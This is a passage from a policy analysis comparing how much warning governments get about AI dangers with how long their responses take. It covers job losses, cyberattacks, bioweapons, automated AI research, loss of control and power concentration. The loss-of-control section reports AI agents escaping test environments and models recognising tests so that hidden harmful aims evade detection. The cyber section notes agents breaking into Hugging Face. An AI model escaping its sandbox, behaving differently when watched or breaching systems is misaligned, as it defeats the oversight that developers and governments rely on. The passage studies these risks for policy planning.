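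The response could still be too slow if the losses spread. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 crisis games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that human-level AI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Because the designers wrote the disruption into the scenarios, the games are not evidence of how likely it is or how fast it would come. They are better evidence about the tools, since players who looked for one adequate to the crisis did not find it.

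The length of the warning is a matter of judgement. If AI spreads through offices gradually, one to three years might pass between a clear fall in junior hiring and mass unemployment. A ministry that needs two years to rebuild its benefits system could finish too late if the gap is shorter than that. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace does not excuse failing to pass measures that would help workers today. This argument is easier to accept for jobs than for most of the dangers below, because the same systems will be needed in ordinary recessions.

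### Cyberattacks

A developer can discover a model's dangerous hacking abilities in its own tests before any criminal has access to it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much the model helped people find flaws in practice.

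A ministry that had planned its defences by the trend would therefore have had about seven months less than it expected. The restricted release gave back some of this time, since about two months passed before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to consumers. Holding a model back gives everyone else more time to prepare, especially if no competitor has an equally capable model to sell.

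Two months is enough for a large software company to fix many flaws and send out the corrections, but too short for a hospital that needs two years to replace old computers. The hospital was also unlikely to be among the selected organisations. Such places can get useful warning only from forecasts of what models will be able to do in two years.

Attacks that have already happened are a later sign, and companies often see them before governments do. Much of the evidence in the Safety Report that criminals and state-backed groups use AI comes from AI companies' analyses of how people misuse their products. The number of attacks can also change sharply between a ministry's scheduled reports. Burnham told parliament that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which means November's total was more than six times the monthly average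 for that period. An official who reads quarterly returns might not learn of such a rise until the new year.

### Biological misuse

In 2025, several companies acted on an early sign of biological danger. They released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting when safety can't be shown allows an earlier response than waiting for proof of danger, but it causes more false alarms. A false alarm of this kind mostly means that the company's models refuse some requests from honest biologists.

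Besides chatbots, scientists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other biological parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and few such tools have safeguards. If a tool is free to download, its maker cannot see who uses it or for what, so no company can notice the first sign of misuse.

The next sign could be people falling ill. Suppose infections with a new virus double every five days if nothing is done to slow them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In those 100 days, infections would double 20 times, so an outbreak discovered at 100 cases would reach about 100 million people. Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial in December 2020, about 11 months after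 scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

A surveillance network that detects an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gives a government about 33 more days to respond. The extra time helps with closing borders, testing, and distributing masks if the government has them, but it does not replace a vaccine or a warning before the pathogen is released.

Spying on hostile groups would not always provide an early sign. In the biological exercise that Shenk and colleagues ran ten times with 119 participants, the AI-generated virus escaped by accident, so there was no planned attack for an intelligence agency to discover.

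### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, it shortens the warning time for every danger that depends on what AI can do. Suppose a ministry expects models to be able to run a payments department on their own in 24 months. If progress doubles in speed, the ministry has 12 months, but parliament still needs as long as before to pass a law.

Outsiders can see such an acceleration only late, when new models score unexpectedly well. Sarma and colleagues think the developers are best placed to track it, but each has reasons not to be the only one to publish figures that could help competitors or attract regulators. The researchers also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they want analysts to follow several indicators continuously.

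METR studied Anthropic unusually closely for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Its team examined the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

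The estimated speed-up is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and state that redactions had taken place. A government therefore receives a warning from a trustworthy source but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

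*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's safety threshold for this danger. The threshold applies if a model could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. It also applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, to two years' worth in one. In that case, AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

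Anthropic's view changed over 15 days, as three versions of its stock market prospectus show. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had stated in the documentation for its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

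Outsiders had already doubted the company's judgement of where it stood. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on weak evidence from a staff survey. In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97.

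The factor was 1.97, with a possible range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too close to the threshold of two for any measurement to settle whether it was crossed. A law that imposed duties at a factor of two would have led to months of argument over which benchmarks to count. Acting on a forecast avoids that delay, and it is sensible when the observations describe research that finished months ago. But it means the people with the best view of the evidence had to use a forecast to decide whether their own warning sign had appeared. Outsiders cannot test that forecast because Anthropic redacted its predictions for future models.

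Reaching the threshold leads mainly to more monitoring. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats from people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models pursue the aims it intends. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company will not promise to follow them alone. No government is required to act when Anthropic reaches its own threshold.

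### Loss of control

The first sign that people are losing control of an AI system would probably be misbehaviour in a test or an escape from the testing environment. Both have happened, and *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* reports escapes by agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Inside Privacy describes the evidence as only early signs, and none of the incidents came close to a permanent loss of control.

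Finding dangerous abilities when testing an AI model is a strong warning, but finding none is only weak reassurance. The Safety Report notes that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee in general.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and a test for such aims never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch the aim 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the model recognises the test and behaves well, so that the test would catch the aim only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. In that case the official would learn very little from the test but might still feel reassured.

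The first warning could also be the harm itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which participants play senior American officials at a National Security Council meeting. RAND designs each of these scenarios as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI, so the players get no warning before the crisis. After four runs, participants prioritised the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan written in advance. None of these can be put in place during the meeting. Britain's AI Security Institute, which could supply some of the analysts, took nearly three years to reach about 100 staff.

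### Concentration of power

AI could also let a small group take or keep power without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that speeds up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing governments to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. The dangers they list include AI-enabled autocracies and a possible takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI.

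The first signs would be hard to interpret because each could be lawful and have an innocent explanation. An army might buy AI that carries out orders without a human operator. A company might keep its best model for its own use, or a government might move an independent testing office closer to its leader. Critics see the American testing centre's move to the White House as such a sign, while others think the move gives the office more influence. Employees, journalists and courts may notice these changes over several years, so there is plenty of warning time, but people disagree about what the changes mean.

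Courts and parliaments may be unable to respond once power has shifted away from them, so a government has to act beforehand, for example by forbidding officials to use AI systems that will carry out illegal orders. A parliament or court should also decide when to raise the alarm, because the ministers who would otherwise decide might be the ones accumulating power.

### Warning time against lead time

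The table compares these estimates. Entries marked (j) are judgements, and the others come from a dated case.

| Consequence | First usable sign | Who sees it first | Warning time | Lead time of a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Fewer jobs for beginners | Payroll companies, statistics offices | 1 to 3 years (j) | 2 years to rebuild a benefits system (j), 6 months to raise payments (j) |
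| Cyberattacks | A model does well in hacking tests | Its developer | About 2 months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Weeks to repair software (j), 2 years to replace old hospital computers (j) |
| Biological misuse | Tests cannot rule out that a model helps novices | Its developer | Months to years before an attack (j), weeks after the first patients (j) | 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccine in Britain |
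| Faster AI research | Internal measures of progress | The company | None for past accelerations at Anthropic, which noticed them afterwards | More than 15 months from o1 to SB 53 taking effect |
| Loss of control | Misbehaviour in a test, or an escape | The developer, or the victim | Anything from none to several years (j) | Nearly 3 years to build the UK institute's staff |
| Concentration of power | A series of lawful but worrying changes | Employees, journalists, courts | Years, but hard to interpret (j) | Years to pass safeguards (j), perhaps impossible afterwards (j) |

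Job losses are the only case in which the warning has a fair chance of being longer than the lead time, and only if the losses build up slowly. In the other rows, a ministry that starts to prepare when the sign appears will usually finish too late, although parts of the response, such as repairing software, can be quick.

For hacking, biological misuse, faster research and most losses of control, an AI company sees the sign first, so a government's warning time begins only when the company tells it. The company's delay in reporting is one of the few numbers in the table that a government can change with limited resources. A reporting rule that cut the delay from three months to two weeks would give officials about ten more weeks, which is longer than the interval between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

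### What governments did with past warnings

Governments have often had a timely warning and not used it. In August 2010 FEWS NET, a famine-warning service funded by the American government, began to warn of a coming food crisis in the Horn of Africa. The United Nations declared a famine in parts of Somalia in July 2011, and much of the aid money arrived only after the declaration. A later estimate put the deaths at about 258,000. Donors had reasons to hesitate despite the warning, including an armed group's control of much of the south and American laws against aiding that group.

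The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the British government ordered a lockdown 53 days later. In its second report (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Such estimates are uncertain, but the size of this one shows how much harm a week's delay can do when infections double every few days.

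The ministry cannot use such cases to estimate how often governments act on warnings, because people rarely investigate a crisis that stayed small because officials heeded a warning. The cases do show that a government can lose most of its warning time after the sign arrives, while leaders decide whether to believe it.

Events since the spring of 2026 support Sarma and colleagues' doubts about tripwires, which are thresholds that trigger a response automatically. Early that year they assessed several indicators and judged that, in security, models had broad knowledge but a limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. Within months Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A government that checked its indicators once a year would have missed both. The American government reacted to new models in June, but with an improvised order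 and no agreed measure of the danger.

Developers also set their thresholds in different places. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of research. One way to reach the highest level of concern in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months. The measures are not identical, but the same speed-up could cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework also has a lower level, based on how much AI helps each researcher. A minister who hears that one company has crossed a threshold and another has not therefore learns little about which of them is more dangerous.

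### A flood trigger in Bangladesh

Humanitarian agencies have tried to remove the delay between warning and decision through forecast-based financing. An agency agrees in advance on the forecast value that counts as a warning, the actions it will take, and the money to pay for them. When a forecast reaches that value, the agency receives the money without a new appeal to donors.

The United Nations used this method on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020. The trigger had two stages. The agencies would get ready if a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance of a severe flood about ten days ahead. They would act if Bangladesh's own forecasting centre then expected the river to rise 0.85 metres above its danger level about five days ahead. The forecasts met both conditions in July, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million.

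The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households by mobile phone, before the flood peaked in most places. Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) that recipients were 36% less likely than similar households to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, their children were eating better, and they had lost less property and taken on less expensive debt. Recipients were not chosen at random, so part of the difference may have other causes, but the results are large for such a small payment.

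The designers accepted from the start that there would be false alarms, which humanitarian workers call "acting in vain." If the forecast probabilities are accurate, a warning at exactly 50% will be wrong half the time. At worst, then, the agencies would pay twice for each real flood, or $106 per household reached before one. The two stages lower the cost, because a first-stage alarm that goes no further uses only some staff time. Poor families can also use the $53 even if no flood comes. A false alarm costs much less here than it did in the 1976 swine flu campaign.

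In the ministry's model, automatic release could make keeping a reserve the best plan, which requires at least a 42.5% chance of a timely response. If signs come early enough 60% of the time, raising the share that lead to action from 50% to 90% would raise that chance from 30% to 54%. Each false alarm would still use 4 of the 8 units in reserve.

Triggers are much easier to design for floods than for AI, however, because forecasters can test them against decades of water levels, and a flood in 2020 resembles one in 1998. Among AI risks, job losses are the most similar to floods, because governments have long records of unemployment and cash is the right first response. For a suspected loss of control, there is no record from which to estimate the rate of false alarms, and shutting down a data centre by mistake could cost its owner and customers far more than $53 each. The two-stage design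 may still be useful there. A weak sign, such as an agent escaping from a test, could automatically put technical staff on call and require the company to hand over its logs within a day. Ministers would still decide whether to shut anything down.

### Networks that wait for a crisis

Many AI dangers cross borders, so an automatic response in one country may not be enough. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the costs of doing nothing are too great to ignore. Governments would then be building their response networks during the emergency, as they did with COVID-19.

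The financial crisis of 2007–08 shows how a little early work can help governments respond quickly. The leaders of the G20 countries first met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could meet so soon partly because their finance ministers had been meeting since 1999, after an earlier crisis in Asia. The G20 was not set up to deal with a collapse in American mortgages, but its members already knew whom to invite and which officials could draft an agreement.

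If Chatham House is right, leaders are unlikely to give an equivalent group for AI emergencies real powers before an emergency occurs. Officials can set up a smaller version without those powers. A finance ministry could agree with its counterparts abroad on who would answer a call at night about a failure in the banks' AI systems, what data each could legally share, and which company engineers they would need. Testing the arrangement with an annual exercise would take a day of officials' time and would not need a place on the cabinet committee's agenda.
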